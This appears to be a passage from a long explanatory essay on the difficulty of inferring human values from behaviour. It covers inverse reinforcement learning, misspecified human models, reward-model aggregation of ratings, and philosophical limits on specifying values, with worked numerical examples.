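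This shows that the degenerate pairs are simple, but not that they are simpler than the sensible pair in the first row. Under a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit, a sensible pair 999,900 bits long could be 200 bits shorter than the degenerate ones, making it about 10⁶⁰ times as probable as each of them. If the sensible pair instead needs 10,000 bits more than the policy, to record which of Alice's actions are mistakes and how bad they are, each degenerate pair is more than 10²⁹⁰⁰ times as probable as the sensible one. Which kind of pair is more probable therefore depends on whether the sensible pair is longer than the policy. Mindermann and Armstrong state only as a conjecture that it is.

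Three observations support the claim that there is no simple way to separate a person's values from their mistakes. First, biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person has to specify how much of each effect is error. Second, judgments about rationality vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and some participants in another study changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Third, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to make the separation.

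The first and third arguments seem weak to me. Alice's policy already includes every quirk of her behaviour, so the sensible pair can be extremely complex and still be the shortest way to generate that policy, just as the laws of motion describe the planets more briefly than a list of their positions. The laws of physics also took a very long time to discover, but that doesn't show they are more complex than the events they explain. The second argument is better, because it concerns information that the behaviour may not contain. If careful observers disagree about which of Alice's actions are mistakes, the shortest program for her behaviour may not resolve the disagreement. That program may not even be divided into a planner and a reward, since there was no evolutionary pressure for brains to be divided that way. I therefore find the conjecture plausible, but much less secure than the theorems.

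The reversed pair in the second row is a problem even if the conjecture is false. One program might store pain as −5 and choose the option with the highest total, while another stores it as 5 and chooses the lowest. Their lengths differ by a few bits at most, and the programming language determines which is shorter. Under Ramachandran and Amir's rule, the AI averages the candidate rewards, so those few bits can determine what it does. If it gives R a probability of 60% and −R a probability of 40%, the average is 0.2 × R, and the AI acts as if it were certain of R. At 50% each, the average is zero, and the AI has no reason to prefer one action to another. If R has a probability of 40% and −R has 60%, the average is −0.2 × R, and the AI works against everything Alice wants.

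### Supplying normative assumptions

The designers could easily rule out the reversed pair by telling the AI that people tend to get more of what they want than they would by chance. They could also exclude the planner that ignores the reward, but a planner that ignores it in every situation except one is nearly as simple and would take its place. Each exclusion relies on a normative assumption, meaning one about which behaviour expresses values and which is error. Observation can't supply these assumptions, because the rival pairs predict the same observations.

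Mindermann and Armstrong think that a few simple assumptions might be enough. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. An AI could in principle start from the same assumptions, although people find it much easier to make these judgments than to write down how they do it.

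Suppose, for example, that designers assume people express regret after 80% of the actions that go against their values and 10% of other actions. If the AI starts with a 50% probability that eating the cake was a mistake, hearing Alice say "I shouldn't have" raises it to 89%. But she may say it only because her friends are on a diet. The 80% and 10% partly define what counts as a mistake, so her behaviour can't show that they are wrong unless the AI makes a further assumption about when she is sincere.

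*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) makes a weaker assumption, that someone can state an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. Its method keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. If the demonstrators come close enough to optimal behaviour, or cover enough different situations between them, the method provably recovers the rewards that would make a perfect demonstrator's behaviour optimal. It doesn't need a detailed model of anyone's biases. In Alice's case, though, someone would have to say how much worse off the cake leaves her by her own standards, which is a large part of what the AI was supposed to find out. The method also keeps the zero reward unless the designers exclude it, because all behaviour is equally good under that reward.

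### Looking inside the brain

Two planners that produce the same behaviour might work differently inside, so a complete model of the brain would add information. It might show that Alice compares her options before she acts, which would count against the planner that ignores what she wants. It might also show that seeing the cake disrupts the process that produced her resolution.

The AI would still have to decide which brain activity represents what Alice wants. When the researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect brain model would help, he guessed that the answer was no without a function that takes a snapshot of the brain and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. If one group of neurons fires strongly when Alice sees cake, the firing might represent a desire that the AI should help her satisfy or a craving that it should help her resist. The AI couldn't tell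 which from an exact record of the firing alone.

A theory of what the brain is for doesn't clearly settle what people want either. Christiano suggests that the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an AI to pursue on their behalf. He allows that cognitive science might produce a better answer, but thinks it more likely to show that the question was not well defined. With brain data, designers would probably need fewer assumptions, but they would still need some.

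### Learning biases across many tasks

The AI might learn a person's biases from data instead of having them specified in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people moving around small grids with rewards on some squares and penalties on others. Some gave in to small rewards nearby, some misjudged the risk of slipping into a penalty square, and some could plan only a few steps ahead. A neural network acted as the planner, taking in a grid and its rewards and returning a policy.

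The simplest approach was to adjust the planner and the rewards together until they reproduced the behaviour. Shah told Daniel Filan in an interview about the paper that an AI maximising the rewards learned this way earned about zero on average, the same as if it had maximised random rewards. As one would expect from the theorem, the pairs fitted the behaviour but the rewards were arbitrary.

Shah and colleagues then assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. That still allows the reversed pair, so they added one of two further assumptions:

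- The AI knows the true rewards for some of the tasks. It learns the planner from those, then holds the planner fixed while it infers the rewards for the rest.
- The person is close to optimal. The researchers first train the network to plan optimally in simulated grids, then let it change to fit the person's behaviour.

Learning the planner could recover rewards better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned much less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this inaccuracy far outweighed the benefit of learning. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person would have worked better.

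That shortcoming is specific to the networks of 2019, and ideal inference would remove it. This could help a lot, because behaviour with a known bias can reveal preferences that rational behaviour doesn't. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone near a dangerous hole who would have to risk falling in to reach the rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so the AI learns nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the AI can learn which one is larger if it knows that the person is an optimist.

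Ideal inference would still need the added assumptions. The first is that people plan in the same way in similar environments. Shah told Filan that he couldn't define this formally, since a single planner can contain a separate rule for every environment. In practice, he relied on the tendency of neural networks to find simple solutions.

Researchers may be able to obtain some known rewards. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who maximises expected utility. An AI could learn a lot about Alice's planning from such choices. But Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, so the way Alice plans when collecting lottery tickets may be a poor guide to how she would plan a city.

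## What does Bayesian inference conclude when its model of people is wrong?

Designers who can't infer a person's biases from behaviour have to assume a model of the person, and any model simple enough to write down will be wrong somewhere. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. Even a large amount of data often neither exposes a bad model nor leaves the AI unsure.

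### Growing confidence in a wrong answer

The statistician Robert Berk worked out in 1966 where a posterior ends up when none of the hypotheses is true. Under some technical conditions, it concentrates on whichever hypothesis comes closest to predicting the data (or on several, if they tie). The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(truth ‖ h) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / h(x))

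Here P(x) is the real probability of an observation x, h(x) is the probability that the hypothesis gives it, and the sum runs over all possible observations. The divergence is zero if the hypothesis predicts perfectly. Each observation changes the logarithm of the odds between two hypotheses, on average, by the difference between their divergences. These changes add up, so the odds in favor of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence grow exponentially with the amount of data. The formula depends on a hypothesis only through its predictions, so Bayesian inference can favor a hypothesis that is wrong about every latent variable.

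Suppose Alice values salad 1 unit more than cake, but at the lunch counter she gives in to temptation and picks cake 70% of the time. An AI uses the Boltzmann model with β at 1 and no term for temptation. If g is the value of salad minus the value of cake, the model gives

P(salad) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

The value of g that makes this 30% is ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85. With that value, the model exactly matches how often she makes each choice, so its divergence is zero. With the true value, +1, the model predicts cake only 27% of the time and its divergence is 0.40. Each lunch therefore multiplies the odds against the true value by about 1.5 on average.

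After n lunches, the posterior for g has a standard deviation of roughly 1/√(n × 0.7 × 0.3). If every value of g was equally probable at the start and 70% of the choices are cake, the AI's beliefs develop like this:

| Lunches observed | Most probable value of g | Standard deviation | Probability that Alice values salad more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.85 | 0.69 | 9% |
| 100 | −0.85 | 0.22 | About 1 in 40,000 |
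| 10,000 | −0.85 | 0.02 | Less than 1 in 10³⁵⁰ |

A better prior would not help for long. If the AI started at 1,000 to 1 in favour of salad, it would still favour cake by about 40 to 1 after 100 lunches.

Reward models trained on preference ratings use the same formula and have the same weakness. If hurried raters want accurate answers but choose the more confident-sounding of two answers 70% of the time, the reward model will score the confident one 0.85 higher, and more ratings would make that number more precise without correcting the error.

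### Why good predictions can hide bad values

Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* distinguishes this problem from overfitting, in which a model fits noise because it has too little data. His example is a straight line fitted to points that lie on a curve. Even with plenty of data and no noise, the slope of the best line depends on which part of the curve the points come from.

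The same thing happens with Alice. When she orders lunch in advance, the cake isn't in front of her, and she chooses salad 73% of the time, as expected for someone with a 1-unit preference. Alice's preference and the AI's model stay the same, but the AI infers a g of +1 if it sees only these orders, −0.85 if it sees only her choices at the counter, and about +0.06, or almost no preference, if it sees an equal mixture of the two.

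Steinhardt also describes shoppers who prefer cold drinks on warm days, and a model of their choices that leaves out the weather. The model might attribute their choices to something else that happens to vary with temperature, become less certain about what the shoppers like, or assign the drinks closer values so that random noise can explain the switching. He expects a mixture of all three in practice. He also warns that calling a variable "the utility function" does not make it the shopper's actual utility function.

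As a remedy, Steinhardt proposes asking for good predictions across many situations, including ones that have not occurred. This would reveal the error about Alice, since a model that infers −0.85 from her choices at the counter predicts far too much cake in her advance orders. He admits that it is unclear how to train a model this way, because nobody observes what would have happened in situations that never arose.

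### Procrastination and dull work

Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. Doing the work lowers the person's utility by 1 unit, and the AI has to infer R, the value of having it done. A rational person would either do the task on the first day, since finishing early is slightly better, or never do it.

Many people behave more like hyperbolic discounters, who divide the weight of anything good or bad that is d days away by 1 + kd. With k at 1, a unit of unpleasant work counts in full today but as only half a unit if it can wait until tomorrow. The next morning the comparison is the same, so the person keeps putting the work off until the last day it can be done.

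One human model assumed that the person was rational apart from an unknown amount of random noise, and a second also allowed for hyperbolic discounting. After six days of waiting, the AI using the first model was very confident that R was less than 1, meaning that the task wasn't worth doing. An assistant acting on that belief might have cleared the paper from the person's calendar. When the person finally did the work, the AI attributed the whole nine days to noise, and its estimate of R returned to roughly its starting value. The AI using the second model never became confident that the person didn't care.

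So a wrong model does not always lead to false certainty. If the AI can adjust how much noise it assumes, a strange enough sequence of actions can make it give up on explaining them. In this case that happened only on the last day, after the AI had been confident and wrong for several days. The second model's task was easy, though, because Steinhardt and Evans had built it to include the bias they were simulating.

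Another example is someone who does a dull task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. The hypothesis that this person enjoys dull tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A hypothesis that includes the goal should do better, but only if it gets the details right.

Suppose the enjoyment hypothesis gives the dull task a 99% probability every day. Over 100 days in which the person does the task on all but one, it assigns the whole record a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0037. The goal hypothesis has the right motive but overestimates the chance of a day off, so it gives each day's actual behaviour a 90% probability and the whole record 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.000027. Bayes' rule therefore favours the wrong motive by about 140 to 1. The goal hypothesis would need to average about 95% per day to match the enjoyment hypothesis.

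If a shortcut to the goal then appeared, the AI would expect the person to ignore it and carry on with the dull task. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a correct account of someone's goals should also predict finer details, such as how the person studies, so inference should eventually favor it. They think this is reasonable but not safe to rely on. For example, linguists had good reason to think sentences have a tree structure, but tree-based language models predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as a simple sequence.

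Incomplete data may make these errors worse. Online records might show a student reading course notes every evening, but they are less likely to show the exam or internship that followed. An AI can also draw the wrong conclusion when it doesn't know what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, and the AI assumes they knew the opening hours, it will infer that they like walking.

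### Which errors do the standard models tolerate?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked exactly how far a person's behaviour can depart from an AI's model of it before the AI infers the wrong reward function. They assumed unlimited data, so the AI finds a reward function that, under its model, would produce precisely the behaviour it sees. They then asked whether this function and the true one have the same best policies or, as a stricter test, rank all policies the same way.

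| Human model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimisation | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy (the variant that Cao and colleagues used) | No simple rule | A wrong randomness setting only |

The Boltzmann model tolerates more error than the other two. If Alice picked cake only 40% of the time, the AI would infer a g of +0.41, which is too small but has the right sign, so it would still order her a salad. At 70%, the condition fails because the best option is no longer the one she is most likely to pick. It also fails for procrastination and addiction when the person usually does what they would be better off not doing.

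All three models also require the AI to know how much the person discounts the future and how actions lead to outcomes. Any error about either removes the guarantee. Skalse and Abate presumed at the time that a slightly wrong discount factor would produce a roughly correct reward, and left the question for later work.

### How much damage can a small error do?

A year later, Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a less encouraging answer in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. For all three standard models, they proved that any error in the discount factor, however small, can leave the inferred reward function at a distance of at least 0.5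 from the true one.

Suppose Alice doesn't care about the park near her house and has a discount factor of 0.9, but the AI assumes 0.89. The AI cannot rule out that she gains 890 units of reward on entering the park and loses 1,000 on leaving it at the next step, because at 0.89 these cancel. At her real discount factor, the loss counts for 900. If the AI settles on this reward and then plans with the correct factor, every visit appears to leave her 10 units worse off, so it keeps her away. Multiplying both the gain and the loss by ten raises the apparent harm to 100 units, and larger multiples raise it without limit.

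A similar result holds for errors about how the world works. Suppose Alice believes the floor is slippery and that a step to the right is equally likely to take her straight right, diagonally up to the right, or diagonally down to the right. One reward function gives her 1 unit for each outcome. Another gives her −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they lead to the same behaviour. If an AI assumes that the floor is dry and that Alice knows it, it calculates that stepping right gains her 1 unit under the first reward function and loses her 1 unit under the second.

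These are worst cases. The distortion in the park is large only because the two rewards are enormous and almost cancel. With rewards of 8.9 and −10, the distortion would be 0.1 units, and a prior that gives low probability to huge, nearly cancelling rewards would mostly remove the problem. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to make a model fail their test, and that restricting the possible rewards might help, provided the true reward is still among them.

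Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that an AI can misjudge what a person wants even when its model of the person's behaviour is almost right. Suppose a person sets a dial between 0 and 1, and the AI sees a single setting, 0.9. It infers that the person likes high settings. But the person might prefer low ones and have an odd habit of stopping at almost exactly 0.9. If the habit covers a narrow enough band, the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from the AI's model, even though the only observation falls inside the band. Hong and colleagues prove that such a person exists for any model and any set of observations, as long as the actions are continuous. They consider such a person unlikely in practice, because the quirks would have to occur exactly where the AI happened to look.

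Their positive result rules out such quirks. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a smoothly curved function of the reward parameters, with a curvature of at least c everywhere. One consequence is that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla can't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model

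The divergence here measures how much the person's real behaviour differs from what the model predicts given their true reward. A better human model therefore lowers the upper bound on the error.

We can apply the formula to Alice if we assume that temptation adds a fixed amount to the pull of the cake and that g lies between −1 and 1. For a slight temptation of 0.1 units, the squared error is 0.010, just under the formula's upper limit of 0.011. A temptation of about 1.85 units makes her choose cake 70% of the time. The limit is then about 15, which guarantees nothing, because the squared error cannot exceed 4 when g is between −1 and 1. The formula is therefore useful only when the human model is already nearly right.

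Hong and colleagues tested how the accuracy of an AI's model of people affects what it infers, first on simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control, and then on real people. They recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and trained a program to imitate them. The AI had to infer where the landing pad was. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the AI's model of the players from near-perfect flying towards their real behaviour, its estimate of the pad's position steadily improved.

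That is evidence that better models help, but in each experiment the AI had only one unknown number to infer. Hong and colleagues also assumed that the data single out one reward function, which is rarely true. Skalse and Abate also object to their measure of error, because two reward functions can be very close numerically and still rank all options in opposite order. For example, a g of +0.01 and a g of −0.01 give opposite rankings, but under the Boltzmann model they differ by only half a percentage point in how often Alice chooses salad.

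The two sets of theorems are compatible. If the possible rewards are few and the person's quirks are smooth, a small modelling error causes only a small inference error, but there is no such guarantee if the AI considers every possible reward function. An AI that has to learn human values in general is closer to the second case than an AI looking for a landing pad is.

### Misjudging the options people had

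When the coffee machine was broken and Alice could only choose tea, the model was wrong about her options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. One has flashy packaging, costs more and holds fewer peanuts, and a shopper buys it without noticing the other. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

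Freedman and colleagues sorted these errors by whether the best option was available to the person, and by whether the robot's model included options the person lacked, omitted options they had, or did both. They then simulated the errors in small grids containing a goal and patches of lava. In every category, the median loss was zero, because the error was usually too small to change what the robot did.

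If the best option is available to the person and the robot knows about it, the person chooses the same thing whatever the other options are. The robot's overlooking an option and imagining an extra one are then opposite errors, and the harm from one cancels the benefit from the other on average, but only if both are equally common. In practice, one may well be more common, since people often fail to notice options that a machine with a full inventory easily detects.

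The worst results came when the person's real choices lacked the best option and the robot's list of those choices both included options the person didn't have and omitted ones they did. Losses there could be ten times as large as in the neighbouring categories. In the extreme case, the robot learns the opposite of the truth. Suppose three meals are worth 6, 3 and 0 to someone, and only the worst is in stock, but the robot thinks the person could have chosen any of them. With β at 1, the robot calculates that the person's choice is e⁶, or about 400, times as probable under exactly reversed values as under the true ones.

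A natural bias can also lead to wrong inferences. In one test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although a better route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The person demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot inferred that the person had rejected the safer route, and so learned a badly wrong reward.

A robot can at least detect some of these errors. If it sees a person do something it thought was impossible, its list of the person's options must be wrong. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot should then fall back on a safe default behaviour.

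### Modelling irrationality correctly

The error in all these cases comes from the mismatch between the person and the model, not from irrationality itself. If the AI knew that temptation added 1.85 units to the pull of the cake, it would estimate g at +1.00 from the same 10,000 lunches, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the strength of temptation varied from day to day and the AI knew by how much, the point at which Alice gave in might even show how strongly she prefers salad.

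*Human irrationality* measured how much assuming the wrong bias harms reward inference. It inferred rewards from simulated people with various biases, first using the correct model of each bias and then using a Boltzmann model for everyone. It reports that using the wrong model harmed the inferences far more than the differences between biases did. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a distant one is too far away to notice. Under the Boltzmann model, this walk makes sense only if the distant reward isn't much larger, so the AI underestimates the distant reward.

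The researchers had the correct model because they had chosen the biases themselves. With real people, an alternative is to assume less. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires only a limit on how far each person falls short of the best behaviour, and its method would avoid the false certainty about Alice. By her own values, choosing cake 70% of the time leaves her an average of 0.7 units per lunch short of the best choice. If the limit is set at 0.7, the method keeps every g between −2.33 and +1. This range includes the true value, but the AI can't tell whether she prefers salad or cake. A limit of 0.5 would rule out the true value, so this assumption can be wrong too.

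### Would considering every hypothesis solve the problem?

A reader of Steinhardt's post argued that a sufficiently capable AI would not have this problem. The reader saw learning human values as a research project in anthropology, and thought the AI doing it should resemble AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives simpler ones more prior probability. If such an AI found that a straight line did not fit a curve, it would try other shapes until one did.

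This is a strong reply for prediction. Suppose the shortest program that gives the right probabilities for human behaviour is K bits long. A simplicity prior gives that program a probability of at least about 2⁻ᴷ, so the probability that the AI assigns to all the data together can be lower than the probability that the program assigns by a factor of at most about 2ᴷ. If K is a million, the total penalty is at most about 690,000 on the logarithmic scale used for KL divergence. Over ten billion observed choices, that averages less than 0.0001 per choice, compared with the 0.40 per lunch that counted against the truth about Alice.

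No real system could run this calculation, and another reader wondered whether a perfectly accurate model of a person would have to include every neuron. Ideal inference has no such limits, so an ideal reasoner would discover that the café was closed, that the student was procrastinating and that Alice orders differently in advance, and it would correctly predict the behavior in each case.

The ideal reasoner avoids misspecification but still faces the planner-reward problem. Its hypotheses are programs that predict behaviour, and no part of a program has to be marked as the person's values. A program that models the cake at the counter as a lapse can make the same predictions as one that models it as what Alice really wants there.

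Steinhardt and Evans make a similar point about Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed. He may be in denial about the health effects, or he may believe he would relapse anyway. The theory that he values smoking accurately predicts his behavior in a wide range of situations, including imaginary ones, so it would pass even the test Steinhardt had proposed as a remedy. Most people would still think an assistant shouldn't offer Bob cigarettes at random moments. Steinhardt and Evans say that people base this judgment on their experience of addiction and their insight into what others value, which are hard to turn into formal assumptions. They conclude that standard IRL algorithms would not find Bob's true values even with unlimited data from randomly chosen imaginary situations.

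## Is there a single set of values for the inference to find?

Steinhardt and Evans assume that Bob has true values when they say that standard IRL would miss them. Bayesian inference needs the same assumption, because a posterior that narrows around a number can be right or wrong only if that number represents a real quantity. There are three reasons to doubt that human values are such a quantity. People may form their preferences as they choose, different people want different things, and even a complete account of what people want may not determine what an AI ought to do.

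### Preferences that depend on the question

Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of winning $10 and another offers a 30% chance of winning $30. Both are worth $9 on average. Someone choosing between them may well take the safer bet, yet put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, looked for this pattern in three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. The students chose one bet from each pair, where one had a better chance of winning and the other had a bigger prize, and later priced each bet separately. Students who had chosen the likelier bet often put a higher price on the other one. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

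Their explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the prize and adjust downwards for the risk, while people choosing between two bets have no natural starting point. The size of the prize therefore matters more in pricing than in choosing.

Suppose Alice usually chooses the safer of two bets but usually puts a higher price on the riskier one. As with her lunches, what an AI infers depends on whether it sees her choices or her prices. An ideal predictor would forecast both correctly and still couldn't tell which bet she prefers. The lunch example stipulated that Alice valued salad more even when she gave in to cake, but there may be no fact about which bet she values more.

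The best reply is that Alice's considered preferences are stable even if her quick answers are not. Suppose she prices the riskier bet at $12 and the safer one at $9, but would choose the safer one. A trader can sell her the riskier bet for $12, swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for $9, leaving her with no bet and $3 poorer. If someone pointed this out, she would probably want to change an answer, but changing either the prices or the choice would make her consistent. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people need not call the original behaviour irrational.

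Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept part of this reply. When people change their minds because they have learned something, an AI can aim at what they would want if they were better informed or had thought longer, which gives the inference a fixed target again. But some changes don't leave a person better informed. People take up an art form to come to appreciate it, and people in oppressive surroundings may stop wanting what they can't have. If an AI serves only current preferences, it may end up manipulating them. If it serves a person's past, present and future selves together, someone has to decide how much each self counts.

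Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that some comparisons have no answer, even for a well-informed person. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may neither prefer one option nor regard the two as equal. If they were equal, adding $100 to one option would make the person prefer it, and it probably wouldn't. No utility function can represent this, because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

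### Constructing a target

If people don't already have a consistent set of values, designers could try to construct one. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have an AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would then act on the wishes that largely agree.

Someone has to decide whose wishes count, how far to extrapolate them and how much agreement is enough. The result may also depend on the order in which people hear arguments during the extrapolation. Suppose Alice would come to distrust ambition if she first heard the case for a quiet life, but distrust a quiet life if she first heard the case for ambition. Even if an ideal predictor could describe both future Alices in full, designers would still have to choose between them. Yudkowsky would let people's own wishes govern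 how the extrapolation is done. But the AI needs some initial procedure for finding out those wishes, and a different procedure could produce a different result.

Armstrong's 2019 research agenda is based more closely on people as they are now. It starts from partial preferences, which are the comparisons a person makes when imagining two situations that differ in a few respects. An AI would combine these into a utility function and adjust their weights using the person's preferences about their own preferences.

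Suppose Alice's craving for cake has a weight of 3 and her wish to stay healthy, which favours salad, has a weight of 2. She would also rather not be ruled by cravings. If that wish halves the weight of the craving, salad wins by 2 to 1.5. If it removes only a quarter, cake wins by 2.25 to 2. Alice may have all three attitudes even if nothing in her head determines how much the third weakens the first. Armstrong wants a good enough utility function rather than the one correct answer, so some arbitrariness is tolerable if every reasonable choice of weights gives a decent result. That is plausible for a choice of lunch, but much less clear when small changes in the weights lead to very different outcomes.

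### What pooled comparisons measure

Even if every person ranked options consistently, an AI that serves many people would have to combine their rankings. Developers already do this when they train one reward model on many people's ratings. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the standard method implicitly applies the Borda count, a voting rule in which an option gets one point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

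Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C in that order, and 40 rank them B, C, A. With unlimited data, and with every pair compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives these results:

| Answer | Borda points | Average share of comparisons won | Fitted reward (A set to 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 × 2 = 120 | 60% | 0 |
| B | 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140 | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40 × 1 = 40 | 20% | −1.24 |

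The fitted model gives B the highest reward, although 60% of people rank A first. It predicts that people will choose B over A 58% of the time, but they do so 40% of the time.

This happens because the model has only one reward for each answer. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its real average win rate. Otherwise, raising or lowering the answer's reward would improve the fit. An answer with a higher reward always has a higher predicted average, so the rewards rank the answers by their real average win rates, which is the Borda order.

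B is a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last and 40 people rank A last. But the result depends on C, which nobody ranks first. If developers had left C out of the comparisons, A would have won by 60 to 40. Raters can also change the result by lying. If 21 of A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's total drops to 119 and A wins with 120.

Many people think an AI should maximise average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted ranking matches average utility if people's departures from the average behave like random noise with the same distribution for every answer. They also give an example where it doesn't. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts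 the students who need it.

The AI can't tell from comparisons alone when this has happened. Suppose reading about the grant makes 80 students worse off by 1 unit each and the other 20 better off by 20 units each. Mentioning it then produces an average gain of 3.2 units. If the benefit were only 2 units, there would be an average loss of 0.4. If each student always picks the answer that is better for them, they give the same answers in both cases, so no amount of comparison data can distinguish the two. When students sometimes choose at random, their consistency carries some information about how much they care, but the AI can use it only if it knows how carefully each student chooses, which was also the difficulty with Alice and her tea.

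An ideal reasoner could discover that there were two groups of raters and learn what each group wanted, instead of being limited to one score per answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues take a step in this direction by giving every answer a distribution of scores, so that disagreement shows up as a wide spread. They tested the method on data in which raters judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without giving the reward model labels for which was which. They then tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts, compared with 13.4% for a distributional model that used the low end of each answer's scores. The distributional model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

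Judging by the low end means that doing badly on one standard is nearly enough to rule an answer out. That may be sensible for harmful requests, but it was the researchers' decision. Their method found the disagreement in the data, which contained nothing about how to resolve it.

### When judgments form a circle

Combining people's rankings also assumes that each person has one. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that for some questions there may be no ranking that people could accept. The argument draws on population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist. One theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four principles that are each hard to reject. Suppose a life at level 100 is excellent, and a life at level 1, 2 or 3 is barely worth living.

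- A thousand people at level 100 are at least as good as any number of people at level 3.
- Raising those thousand people to 101, and adding a vast number of others at level 1, does not make things worse.
- If the added group is large enough, having everyone at level 2 is at least as good as that very unequal population.
- Having everyone at level 3 is better than having the same number of people at level 2.

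The last three principles together imply that the vast population at level 3 is better than the original thousand. This contradicts the first principle, so no ranking satisfies all four.

Eckersley expects human supervisors to make the same incompatible judgments when they compare outcomes two at a time, so learning from people doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose they agree with each of the four judgments 90% of the time, and an AI fits a Boltzmann model with one score per population. By symmetry, the best fit gives all four populations the same score. More data then makes the AI more confident that a thousand excellent lives and a vast number of barely tolerable ones are equally good, which hardly anyone believes.

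Perhaps one of the principles is mistaken. Some philosophers reject the first and accept that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a thousand excellent ones. If they are right, a consistent ranking exists, and careful reflection might lead people to it. Eckersley replies that people don't agree on which principle to give up, so it would be irresponsible at present to build one answer into a system that makes high-stakes decisions.

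Eckersley prefers an AI that can treat two outcomes as incomparable. A short proof shows that such an AI must be unsure about at least two of the four comparisons, because being sure of three would settle the fourth. It would then need a rule for acting when unsure, such as asking a person, doing nothing or choosing at random. Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. The issue is less remote than the example suggests, since a system that allocates doctors' time already trades length of life against quality of life and fertility.

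### From what people want to what an AI should do

Suppose everyone agreed about everything. An AI that had learned this would know a fact about people, and David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what ought to be done. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, uses this gap in an argument against relying on any fixed representation of human values, including those produced by IRL, RLHF and Constitutional AI. The argument has four premises:

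1. Behaviour does not determine what ought to be done. A rater may choose an answer out of ethical commitment, on a whim, to conform or by misunderstanding the options, and the record looks the same in every case.
2. Values are plural and often incommensurable. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri holds that there is no correct exchange rate between values such as liberty and equality, so no utility function can represent them completely.
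3. A capable AI changes the world its designers had in mind. An assistant trained to ask for consent may win so much trust that users approve things they would once have refused. It still obtains explicit approval, but the approval no longer protects their autonomy.
4. The known remedies undermine one another. For example, an AI can respect plural values by keeping several objectives separate, but this requires the objectives to keep their meaning, which the third premise denies.

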